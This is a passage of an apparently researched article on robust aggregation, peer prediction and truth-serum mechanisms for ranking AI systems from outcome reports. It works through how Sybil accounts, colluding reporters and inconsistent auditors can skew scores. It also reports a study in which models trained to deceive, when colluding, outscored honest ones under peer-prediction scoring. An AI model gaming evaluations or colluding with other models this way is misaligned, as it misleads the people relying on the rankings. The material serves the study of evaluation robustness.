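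The computation needed to compare every pair of participants also grows quickly, since 10,000 participants form about 50 million pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies this as a limit on FoolsGold's use in large systems.

FoolsGold would be a poor fit for success-or-failure reports because it relies on honest participants differing from each other. The honest clients of a reliable AI system nearly all report success, so penalizing similar reports would reduce their influence too.

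### How many attackers are realistic?

Many of these experiments assume that the attacker controls 20% or more of the devices, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations. To control a quarter of them, an attacker would need 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 each.

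They argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or control the updates of at most 0.01%. The table shows how attacks of that size affected a model's accuracy when the server used the ordinary mean.

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (images) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
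| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the mean is highly robust in practice. That seems fair for false data, but a loss of nine or ten points of accuracy from one device in 10,000 is still serious. The evidence for simple defenses is stronger. With robust rules, attacks using 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Just shrinking any update above a certain size worked as well as much more complicated methods.

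Robust rules can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR10, with 1,000 participants whose data differed, the mean reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%, presumably because Krum discards all but one update in each round. Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%.

Rankings of AI systems can't rely on attackers being this rare. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already stopped Sybil attacks, and say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. A US phone verification costs 26 cents, about a hundredth of the price of a phone. Many agents in the ERC-8004 registry have so few reports that one false report is far more than 1% of the total.

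### When honest participants disagree

More participants don't necessarily solve the problem. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that, if honest participants' data differ only by chance, the trimmed mean's error is roughly proportional to

*α*/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*)

where *α* is the dishonest share, *m* is the number of participants, and *n* is here the amount of data each one has. Adding participants shrinks only the second term. To shrink the first, each participant needs more data, which in a ranking would mean more tasks per reporter.

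Even that doesn't help if honest reporters have truly different experiences. Suppose 100 clients each report B's success rate on their own tasks, and the operator knows that up to 20 of them are lying. Eighty report 85% and twenty report 60%. There are two possible explanations:

- The twenty low reports are lies, and B's average among honest clients is 85%.
- The twenty low reports are honest and come from clients with unusually hard tasks, while twenty of the 85% reports are lies. B's average among honest clients is then 78.75%, which is below A's 80%.

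The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule based only on them must give the same estimate. An estimate of 85% is 6.25 points too high in the second case and wrongly ranks B above A. An estimate halfway between the two averages would be off by about 3.1 points in either case. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 85%, and so ignore the clients with unusual tasks.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) measure an aggregation rule by its worst squared error divided by the variance among honest participants. They show that when *f* of *n* participants are dishonest, this ratio is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for every rule that keeps it finite. With 20 dishonest participants out of 100, the ratio is at least one third. If honest participants' success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst-case error is therefore at least 5.8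 points, which is more than B's lead over A.

Their paper also contains the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its introduction. With the same 20% of attackers and 10-point standard deviation, the worst-case error under their formulas is between 11.5 and 21.1 points for Multi-Krum if it averages 80 updates, and between 12.6 and 27.9 for Krum. Typical errors may be much smaller, but neither rule's guarantee is precise enough to separate A from B.

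Training a model can be harder still, because honest participants may disagree more when the model is far from its best settings. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe this with two numbers. *G* measures the disagreement that remains at the best settings, and *B* measures how fast disagreement grows away from them. They prove that the breakdown point is 1/(2 + *B*²) instead of one half. If *B* is 1, a third of the participants can defeat any method. Below the breakdown point, every method can still have an error of at least

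(1/8*μ*) × *f* *G*² / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*)

where *μ* describes how steeply the model's errors rise away from the best settings. When the task is just to average success rates, *B* is zero and the breakdown point stays at one half. For the 100 clients above, the formula gives the same 3.1 points as the halfway answer.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proposes reducing disagreement by averaging small random groups of updates before applying a robust rule. Groups of three cut the variance to about a third, but if 10% of participants are dishonest, up to 30% of the groups may contain a dishonest participant. No such method can get below the lower bound, because the two explanations would still produce the same reports.

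### Robust averages of outcome reports

Rankings have one advantage over federated learning, which is that they may need only one number per system. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million of them.

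But if each report is just a success or a failure, robust averages don't help. A has 160 successes in 200 reports and B has 170, so the median report for both is "success". Krum would also choose "success" for both.

The trimmed mean can separate them, but it gives no extra protection, because an invented failure looks the same as a real one and there are no outliers to remove. If it drops 10% of reports at each end, it removes only successes at the top and only failures at the bottom, so a success rate of *p* becomes (*p* − 0.1)/0.8. A then scores 87.5% and B 93.75%. This formula never changes the order of two systems, so 13 invented failures still put A ahead of B, as they did with the ordinary success rate. If the rule drops 20% at each end, both systems score 100%.

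Robust averages become useful if the ranking first calculates a success rate for each reporter. Suppose B has 100 honest reporters whose success rates average 85%. Of these, 50 saw rates above 85%, 19 saw between 80% and 85%, and 31 saw less than 80%. To bring B below 80%, an attacker needs seven fake reporters with rates of 0% if the ranking uses the mean, and 39 if it uses the median.

That is a real improvement, but 39 fakes are only 28% of the 139 clients, far below the median's breakdown point of one half. The fakes also don't need to report anything suspicious, because reporting 79% lowers the median as much as reporting 0%. At 26 cents per account, the attack would cost about $10, so the median is useful only if something else limits how many accounts an attacker can create. The median also gives a client with one task the same influence as a client with a thousand. If most clients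 have done only one task, those clients' rates are all 0% or 100%, which brings back the original problem.

### Robust averages of AI evaluators

Two recent papers apply these rules to parties that evaluate AI systems. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) had five small programs score 2,000 answers from language models. The mean score had a correlation of 0.581 with a measure of how many words each answer shared with a reference answer, and the median score had a correlation of 0.748. One program tended to give better answers lower scores, and the median limited its influence. However, the programs compared each answer with the same reference answer, which a real network usually wouldn't have.

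The median did not protect against a large dishonest majority. When 80% of evaluators were malicious and lowered their scores, the payment to the model's operator fell by 52.1% under the mean and 57.2% under the median. The median was almost certain to fail because four of the five evaluators were malicious and the system sampled three for each answer, so every sample included at least two malicious evaluators.

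Tian and colleagues also tried giving more weight to evaluators who agreed with the group. This worked no better than the mean, partly because an evaluator gained weight whenever its score was within five points of the group's on a ten-point scale. Nearly every evaluator could therefore reach the maximum weight.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors that check whether a language model treats two groups of people equally. Each auditor, such as a hospital or an employer, tests the model on its own private records and shares only the totals. A dishonest auditor working for the model's provider can invent totals that make an unfair model look fair. The table shows how often this succeeded in simulated audits with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones.

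| Method | Unfair model passes as fair | Average error in the measured gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up all totals | 97% | 15.8 points |
| Median | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Trimmed mean | 41% | 9.0 points |
| Auditopus | 3% | 3.4 points |

Even when every auditor was honest, the median passed a moderately unfair model in 15% of runs and the trimmed mean did so in 20%, because the auditors had such different records that their results didn't cluster around the right answer. When the auditors had similar records, the median was about as accurate as Auditopus, the method that Biswas and colleagues propose.

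Auditopus compares each auditor with its own past instead of with other auditors. An honest hospital's patients may be unusual, but its results should be similar from one round to the next. The attackers in these tests were inconsistent because they kept changing their totals to cancel out the honest ones. If an auditor's new results differ from its earlier ones by *S* standard deviations on the most suspicious of three measures, Auditopus multiplies their weight by 1/(1 + *S*)².

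An auditor could exploit this formula by inventing one set of totals and repeating it every round. Its *S* would be close to zero, so it would keep nearly its full weight. An honest auditor's results vary by chance, which by the same formula reduces its average weight to about a fifth. Biswas and colleagues note that consistent attackers can evade this kind of check, but argue that such attackers can't respond to honest reports. The team tested only attackers who adapt. Their system also admits only approved auditors, so it assumes there are no Sybils.

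### Competitors who train a model together

All these rules are designed to limit the damage from dishonest participants, whatever their motives. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) considers companies that want a good model for themselves and a bad one for their competitors. In the simplest version, each company shares the average of its data to help estimate an unknown number. A company gains when its own estimate improves and when its competitors' estimates get worse.

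Without penalties, a company can gain by adding random noise to what it shares. It can subtract that noise from its own copy of the result, so the noise harms only the others. As long as competitors give any weight to the shared result, adding more noise is always better for the company. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise.

Dorner and colleagues' remedy is to fine each company in proportion to the squared distance between its report and the average report, and to share the fines among the other companies. Suppose one of ten companies adds noise with a variance of 100. This raises each competitor's expected squared error by 1, and the company gains the same amount. Its expected fine minus its share of the others' fines rises by 80 times the penalty rate, so any rate above 1/80 makes the noise unprofitable. When everyone is honest, the expected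 payments cancel out. Other equilibria exist, but Dorner and colleagues consider them hard to coordinate on. The fines also discouraged noise in experiments with neural networks.

For cases where fines aren't possible, they propose sending less accurate results to companies whose reports look suspicious. They later corrected this part of the paper, after a missing assumption came to light in an attempt to check its proofs with a language model and the proof checker Lean. A company that doesn't use the shared result loses nothing by receiving a less accurate one, so this penalty doesn't deter it from sabotaging the others. A's deployer is in this position, because it can attack B's score without using the ranking.

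Fines would also be hard to set in a ranking. Suppose B leads A by just under one point, B's score is the average of 100 clients' success rates, and overtaking B is worth $10,000. To lower B's average by one point with one account, A's deployer has to report a rate about 100 points too low. A fine of $1 per squared point from the average would cancel the gain. But if honest clients' rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, an honest client 20 points from the average would owe $400 and get back only about $100 from the others' fines.

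Sybil identities would make the fine useless. If A's deployer controls ten of the 100 accounts, each can report a rate for B just 10 points below the average. Together they still lower B's score by one point, but each owes no more than a typical honest client, so the refunds cover the fines.

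## Peer prediction: paying reporters for informative agreement

Fining clients whose reports differ from the average also punishes honest clients with unusual results. Peer prediction instead pays reporters, and is designed to make honesty their most profitable choice even when their results are unusual. Each payment depends on how one person's report relates to another's, so nobody has to establish the ground truth.

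The theory assumes that reporters care only about these payments. As Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) note in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, this means it doesn't cover a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. It therefore doesn't cover deployers either. Peer prediction might still get ordinary clients, who have no stake in the ranking, to look carefully and report what they see.

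### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose an AI system succeeds on 80% of its jobs. Two clients inspect the same finished job, and each sees the result correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both see a success on 65% of jobs, and both see a failure on 17%.

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two clients $1 each when their reports match. Honest clients match 82% of the time, so each earns 82 cents on average. If both always report "success", each earns the full dollar without looking at the job. This is an uninformative equilibrium because the reports don't depend on what the clients saw, and neither client gains by changing her answer alone.

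This example also has what economists call a truthful equilibrium, in which each reporter expects to earn the most by being honest if the others are honest. A client who sees a failure knows there is a 65% chance that the other client saw it too, so she expects to earn more by reporting it if she thinks the other will be honest.

With a better system, truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium. If the system succeeds on 95% of jobs, a client who sees a failure has probably made a mistake, and there is a 64% chance that the other client saw a success. Under output agreement, she then earns more by reporting a success, even if the other client is honest. With observers this accurate, this happens once the success rate exceeds 90%, so the scheme suppresses reports of failure for the best systems, where those reports matter most to the ranking.

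*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that output agreement collects only what everyone knows. If everyone knows that a system usually works, but only the person who inspected this job knows that it failed, the mechanism won't collect the report of failure. The paper also proves that no mechanism can do much better without assumptions about how people's information is related.

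### Paying for a good forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) made such assumptions in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which appeared in a journal in 2005 and gave peer prediction its name. Their mechanism has three steps:

1. The operator starts with a forecast of what a second client, the peer, will report.
2. The first client reports what she saw, and the operator updates the forecast to take account of it.
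3. The peer reports, and the operator pays the first client according to how well the updated forecast predicted the peer's report.

The payment comes from a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters earn the most on average only by reporting the probabilities they believe. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast that gave that outcome 65% scores −0.43, and one that gave it 12% scores −2.12. The scores are negative, but adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change which report is best.

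The table shows how this works for a client who has seen a failure.

| | System succeeds on 80% of jobs | System succeeds on 95% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance that an honest peer reports failure | 65% | 36% |
| Operator's forecast of that if she reports "failure" | 65% | 36% |
| Operator's forecast of that if she reports "success" | 12% | 10% |
| Her average score for "failure" | −0.65 | −0.65 |
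| Her average score for "success" | −1.42 | −0.88 |

In the last column, the client still expects her peer to report a success, but reporting the failure pays better because it makes the operator's forecast as uncertain as she is. The proof of the general result uses the same reasoning. If the peer is honest, a true report makes the operator's forecast equal to the client's own belief, and a strictly proper rule pays most for that forecast. The proof requires that seeing a success and seeing a failure lead to different forecasts.

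Honesty is still only one of several equilibria. With the 80% system, honest clients score −0.44 on average, while two clients who always say "success" score −0.13. Two who always say "failure" score −0.42, which is also slightly better than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that this is unavoidable with two reporters, one job and two possible answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that when many people report on the same job, a specially chosen scoring rule can make honesty score higher than any other equilibrium.

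The operator can also have clients fund each other's payments, so that net payments always sum to zero. Miller and colleagues point out that the clients then can't all gain by colluding. But they don't lose money either, and they avoid the work of inspecting anything.

### What the forecasts require

Inspecting a job takes time, so the payments have to be large enough to cover it. With the 80% system, a client who inspects the job scores 0.20 more on average than one who reports "success" without inspecting it. If inspecting takes $1 worth of her time, the operator must multiply the scores by about five. The worst score is then a loss of $10.53. So that no client ever owes money, the operator has to add that much to every payment, which means an honest report costs the operator about $8.30 on average. Collecting a deposit from clients would be cheaper, but an honest client would sometimes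 lose more than $7 because her peer made a mistake.

The operator and the clients also need a common prior, which means the same starting beliefs about how often the system succeeds and how accurately people judge it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these from past ratings. They assume that a product's quality doesn't change, and warn that if sellers vary their quality, one rating could stop being informative about the next. An update can change an AI system overnight. Suppose the operator still believes that a system succeeds half the time, as an old version did, but clients know that the new one succeeds on 95% of jobs. A client who sees a failure now scores higher on average for hiding it (−0.74) than for reporting it (−1.17). Miller and colleagues propose letting clients report such private beliefs separately, which makes the form longer and the calculation harder.

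Experts pose a related problem because they may notice things their peers miss. Suppose a programmer finds a subtle bug and thinks her peer has only a 30% chance of noticing it. With the 80% system, she scores −0.72 on average if she reports "success" and −0.87 if she reports the bug. Reporting the bug gives her a better expected score only if she thinks her peer has at least a 36% chance of finding it too. Miller and colleagues compare this to an employee who says what the boss is likely to think. They recommend asking about enough separate aspects of quality that nothing else a reporter notices would help predict the peer's answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies this situation, in which reporters notice more than they can report.

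### Subtracting agreement on different jobs

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to avoid rewarding constant answers without knowing the prior. Each client reports on several jobs. In the simplest version, two clients earn a point if their reports match on a job they both inspected, and lose a point if one client's report on one job matches the other's report on a different job. They don't know in advance which jobs will be used for which comparison.

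Honest clients in the two-observer example report "success" 74% of the time, so their reports on different jobs match 61.5% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). Their reports on the shared job match 82% of the time, so their average payment is 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205. Clients who always report "success" match on both shared and different jobs every time, so their payment is 1 − 1 = 0.

| What the two clients do | Output agreement | Dasgupta-Ghosh |
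|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.82 | 0.205 |
| Both always report "success" | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always reports "success" | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they saw | 0.82 | 0.205 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anybody more. This holds even if some clients are more accurate than others, as long as all of them can do better than guessing. If both clients agree to report the opposite of what they saw, they earn only what they would have earned by being honest. If every job has some chance, however small, of being judged by a trusted reporter who is honest and does better than guessing, careful, honest reporting is essentially the only equilibrium. The operator doesn't need to know who the trusted reporters are.

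The rule also gives the programmer who found the subtle bug somewhat more reason to report it. Reporting the bug earns her more on average if the chance that her peer also reports a failure is above 26%, the usual rate of failure reports. She estimates that chance at 30%, so honesty is in her interest.

The payments are noisy, however. An honest client gains a point on about 32% of shared jobs, loses one on 11% and gets nothing on the rest. They also shrink as the system improves. If the system succeeds on a share *p* of jobs and both clients see the result correctly with probability *q*, honesty earns an average of

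2*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)²

This is 0.205 for an 80% system, 0.061 for a 95% system and 0.013 for a 99% system. To cover $1 of effort, a point would have to be worth about $5, $16 and $79 respectively. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the payment falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain, and their method for setting payment sizes needs a known limit on that certainty. With a 99% system, an honest client who disagreed with her peer could lose $79 for one report, and few people would accept that risk for a dollar's worth of work.

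### Correlated Agreement

Many outcome reports have more than two possible answers. Suppose clients can say that a job failed, partly worked or worked, and that they give these answers 20%, 20% and 60% of the time. The table shows how much more or less often each pair of answers occurs when two clients report on the same job than when they report on different jobs. For example, both clients say "failed" 10% of the time on the same job and 4% of the time on different jobs, a difference of 0.06.

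| | Failed | Partly worked | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| **Partly worked** | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| **Worked** | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule pays only for identical answers, so honest clients earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.32. But clients often disagree about whether a bad job was a partial success or a failure. If both report every partial success as a failure, these disagreements become matches and the clients earn 0.40, so the rule pays them more for hiding the difference between the two outcomes.

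Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism fixes this by counting two answers as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive. "Failed" and "partly worked" then match each other, so honest clients also earn 0.40 and have no reason to merge the two answers. When there are only two possible answers and honest clients tend to agree, the mechanism is the same as the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule.

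Correlated Agreement guarantees what Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any combination in which somebody answers without looking pays strictly less. Honest clients earn the sum of all the positive entries in the table, which is the maximum possible. A client who always gives the same answer earns the sum of whole rows or columns, which is zero.

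The guarantee allows ties, though. In the example, reporting every partial success as a failure earns 0.40, the same as honesty. Lazy clients lose nothing by doing this, so a ranking that depends on partial successes has no protection against it. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this type can remove such ties using only information about which entries are positive. For some tables, even the exact numbers aren't enough.

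They checked how common the problem is using 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition for the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, and none of those with more than three did. Correlated Agreement could distinguish all the grades on roughly half of the questions. To get these figures, they treated the students' grades as honest, because they had no other way to estimate the table.

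An operator who doesn't know the table can estimate it from the reports, using half the jobs to work out which answers match and the other half to calculate payments. The number of jobs needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two answers to ten would take about 125 times as many jobs for the same guarantee.

### When every client has a different job

In all of these examples, two people inspect the same job. In most rankings of AI systems, each client brings her own job and nobody else sees the result. Two clients' reports are then related only because they concern the same system. If everyone already knows that the system succeeds 80% of the time, one client's failure doesn't help predict whether another client's job will succeed, so the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment for honesty falls from 0.205 to zero. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same weakness in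 an attempt to elicit honest grades. When a peer's information is independent of one's own, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one.

Reports do help predict each other before the system's quality is known. Suppose the operator of a Miller-style mechanism starts with no opinion about how often clients will report success. The first report moves the forecast for the next from 50% to either 67% or 33%, and a client who falsely reports a success loses 0.23 points on average. After 200 reports, of which 148 are successes, the next report moves the forecast from 73.8% to either 73.9% or 73.4%. A client who reports a failure as a success now loses 0.00006 points on average. The operator would have to multiply the scores by about 16,000 to make that lie cost a dollar.

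Peer prediction with separate jobs could therefore be useful for a new system but is nearly useless for an established one. The obvious remedy is to have two people inspect some of the same jobs. This costs more, and many clients won't want a stranger to see their code or medical records.

### Agreeing about something else

Even when clients share jobs, they may find it easier to agree on something other than whether the job succeeded. Shnayder and colleagues warn that students might grade essays by their length. Grading by length takes less effort than reading the essays, and it also earns higher rewards if graders agree more about length than about quality.

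Two accounts with the same owner can do this by reporting "success" on odd-numbered jobs and "failure" on even-numbered ones. Their reports always match on shared jobs and match half the time on different jobs, so they earn 0.5 each, more than twice what honest clients get. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out this kind of collusion by assuming that clients don't know who their peers are, but Sybil identities can follow the same rule everywhere without knowing. The trick earns nothing against an honest peer, so it pays better than honesty only when at least 29% of possible peers use it. The 20 linked accounts on BNB Smart Chain wrote far more than 29% of its reports.

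Honest people may also rely on the same source. Suppose the clients in the example ask the same language model whether each job succeeded, and the model is right 90% of the time. Two clients who copy its answer always match on a shared job, so they earn 1 − 0.615 = 0.385 instead of 0.205. A client who copies while her peer works carefully still earns 0.205, as much as if she had done the work herself. Copying therefore never earns less than honest effort, and it takes almost no time.

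*Evaluating LLM-Corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang et al., 2025) studies crowd workers who copy from language models. Its method gets a language model's answers to the same questions and measures how much the workers agree beyond what those answers explain. In the example, the operator could compare only jobs on which the model gave the same verdict. Copiers always repeat that verdict, so they earn nothing. Careful clients still earn about 0.096, because they tend to notice the same mistakes by the model. But honesty pays less than half of what it did before, and the operator has to know which model people are copying. If people copy a different model, its mistakes would look like independent human judgment.

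### What people do when paid this way

*Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao and colleagues, was the first controlled test of whether people choose the truthful equilibrium. The main experiment had 1,988 players, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each player secretly received a piece of candy from a house chosen at random. M&M's made up 20% of the candy at one kind of house and 70% at the other, and the rest was gummy bears. Players then reported which candy they had received, and their pay depended on how their reports compared. Most groups played 20 rounds together. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's past reports.

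| How players were paid | Honest players would earn | Players who all give one answer earn | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 3, best pay for all saying "M&M's" | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | Share of games in which everyone said "M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46% |
| Groups of 3, equal pay for either answer | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games settled on everyone saying "gummy bears" |
| Groups of 4, identical answers not stable | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
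| Groups of 4, identical answers pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| Alone, fixed pay of $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The amounts are for one round, and each player received the average over all rounds as a bonus. In the two groups of three, at most about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Changing the payments in the groups of four stopped players from all giving the same answer, but didn't make them honest. In the last of those groups, players earned an average of $0.57, more than honesty would have paid.

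Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. The comparison with fixed pay is imperfect because the fixed-pay players worked alone and never saw anyone else's answers. Players also needed no effort to find out which candy they had. In a real ranking, a client with fixed pay might skip the inspection, and paying for effort is one of the main reasons to use peer prediction. The experiment also didn't test the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule or Correlated Agreement, under which constant answers earn nothing.

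It is also easier to settle on a shared answer over many rounds in the same small group than among thousands of anonymous clients. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study from the same year in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, but it offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on one. Clients of an AI system would usually have only two, and "success" is an obvious one to choose. A later attempt to use peer prediction for long-term forecasting provides little evidence either way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that Mechanical Turk participants in its randomized trial made worse forecasts than random guessing under every payment rule.

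### Scoring AI models by their answers

Language models can now estimate how likely a whole written answer is, so peer prediction no longer needs a short list of possible reports. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses these estimates to extend the 2005 mechanism to written evaluations. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores the AI models themselves by how well their answers predict each other.

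All the models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read then receives

ln P(other answer, after reading) − ln P(other answer, before reading)

An answer scores ln 5, or about 1.6 points, if reading it raises the probability of another answer from 1% to 5%. The method then sums these scores over all pairs of models. The idea is that someone who solved a problem can often guess where others went wrong, while a wrong or evasive answer does little to help predict a right one.

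This avoids the problem of separate jobs because every model gets the same questions. But somebody has to choose those questions and run the models, which is much closer to a central test than to collecting outcome reports.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models and experts share a common prior, that each tries only to maximize its own score, and that they don't collude. "Honest" means giving the answer the model arrived at, so a popular mistake could still score well. The guarantee applies only to models that are trained or choose their answers to maximize the score, so whether the method works on other models has to be tested by experiment.

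A second theorem drops the common prior and lets models and experts hold different beliefs, provided that the beliefs all come from the same population and there is a limit to how much they differ. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts. For example, suppose there are four possible answers, and no probability differs by more than a factor of about 12, either between two sets of beliefs or because of reading another answer. The theorem then requires about 3,900 models and as many experts for 95% certainty that lying gains at most 0.1 points. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the main experiments used only four models and one expert.

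Those experiments used 37,079 questions with known answers, but the scoring method had no access to the answers. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct ratings of each answer worked less well.

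The method was also better at spotting deception when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer makes its prediction worse than it would a strong expert's.

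The scores had mixed results in ranking models by ability. Larger models generally scored higher, and across subjects the average score correlated at 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Results also depended on the choice of expert. In a test on individual answers, scores from an expert with 500 million parameters correlated at 0.19 with correctness, while scores from one with 7 billion correlated at −0.16. The researchers recommend testing experts on a few questions with known answers, so the operator still needs some ground truth.

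Collusion remains an open problem. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models outscored them. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when half of the models were deceptive, but the results were inconsistent when three of the four were.

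## The Bayesian truth serum

Miller and colleagues' mechanism works only if the operator knows what clients believed before they used the system. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method that gets this information from the clients themselves. Each client answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. Answers that are more common than clients predicted score well. Prelec called the method the Bayesian truth serum, after Bayes' rule for updating beliefs from evidence.

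### How the scores work

For each possible answer *k*, let *x*ₖ be the share of clients who gave it, and let *ȳ*ₖ be the geometric mean of all the clients' predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) Everyone who gives answer *k* receives its information score:

information score = ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ)

Each client also receives a prediction score. If she predicted a share *y*ₖ for each answer, it is

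prediction score = Σ *x*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x*ₖ)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less.

Suppose 100 clients inspect the same finished job. Thirty report a failure, but all 100 had predicted that only 15% would.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30% | 15% | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.62 |
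| Success | 70% | 85% | ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 | −0.27 |

Each client's total includes a prediction score of −0.07. The minority answer scores higher here, whereas rewarding agreement would have favored the majority. Under these formulas, the clients' totals always add up to zero, so some clients' gains are offset by others' losses.

### Why honesty pays

The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about other people's. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of a survey about exaggerating tax deductions. People who have done it give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. They also know that others will give lower estimates, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction.

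The same reasoning works for an AI system. Suppose an update has left a system either sound, so that 10% of clients see a failure, or faulty, so that 30% do. Clients think both are equally likely, and each has her own job. A client who sees a failure now puts the chance of a faulty update at 75% and predicts that 25% of clients will report failures. One who sees a success puts it at 44% and predicts 19%. If everyone else is honest and the crowd is large, they can expect these information scores:

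| What the client saw | If she reports "failure" | If she reports "success" |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Success | −0.20 | 0.01 |

Both do best by telling the truth, even though a client who sees a failure still expects most others to report success.

The two clients make different predictions only because neither knows whether the update is faulty. If everyone knew that the system fails on 20% of jobs, all clients would predict 20%, and either answer would score zero. So when clients report on separate jobs, the truth serum is as weak as other kinds of peer prediction once a system's failure rate is well known.

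### What the proof assumes

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that clients start with the same beliefs, so two clients who saw the same thing should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real predictions vary considerably even among people who give the same answer. An operator could easily check this assumption from the predictions, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* found no study that reported doing so.

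The proof also assumes that clients care only about their scores, as Prelec (2019) states explicitly in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*. The proof therefore doesn't cover deployers. Even clients with no stake could all report "success" and predict that everyone else will too. Each would then score zero, which is also the average for honest clients.

Finally, the crowd must be large, and how large depends on beliefs that the operator doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people in which lying can score better than telling the truth. Adapted to AI, the example has a system with a 70% chance of being good. Clients see a success 80% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it isn't. A client who sees a success can expect to score −0.45 for reporting it and 0.30 for reporting a failure.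 With so few people, the formula compares the predictions with one other client's report, and adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to avoid shares of zero. The measured share of successes is therefore either one third or two thirds. In this example, the measured share is always lower than the prediction, so "failure" always looks surprisingly common.

### A version for small groups

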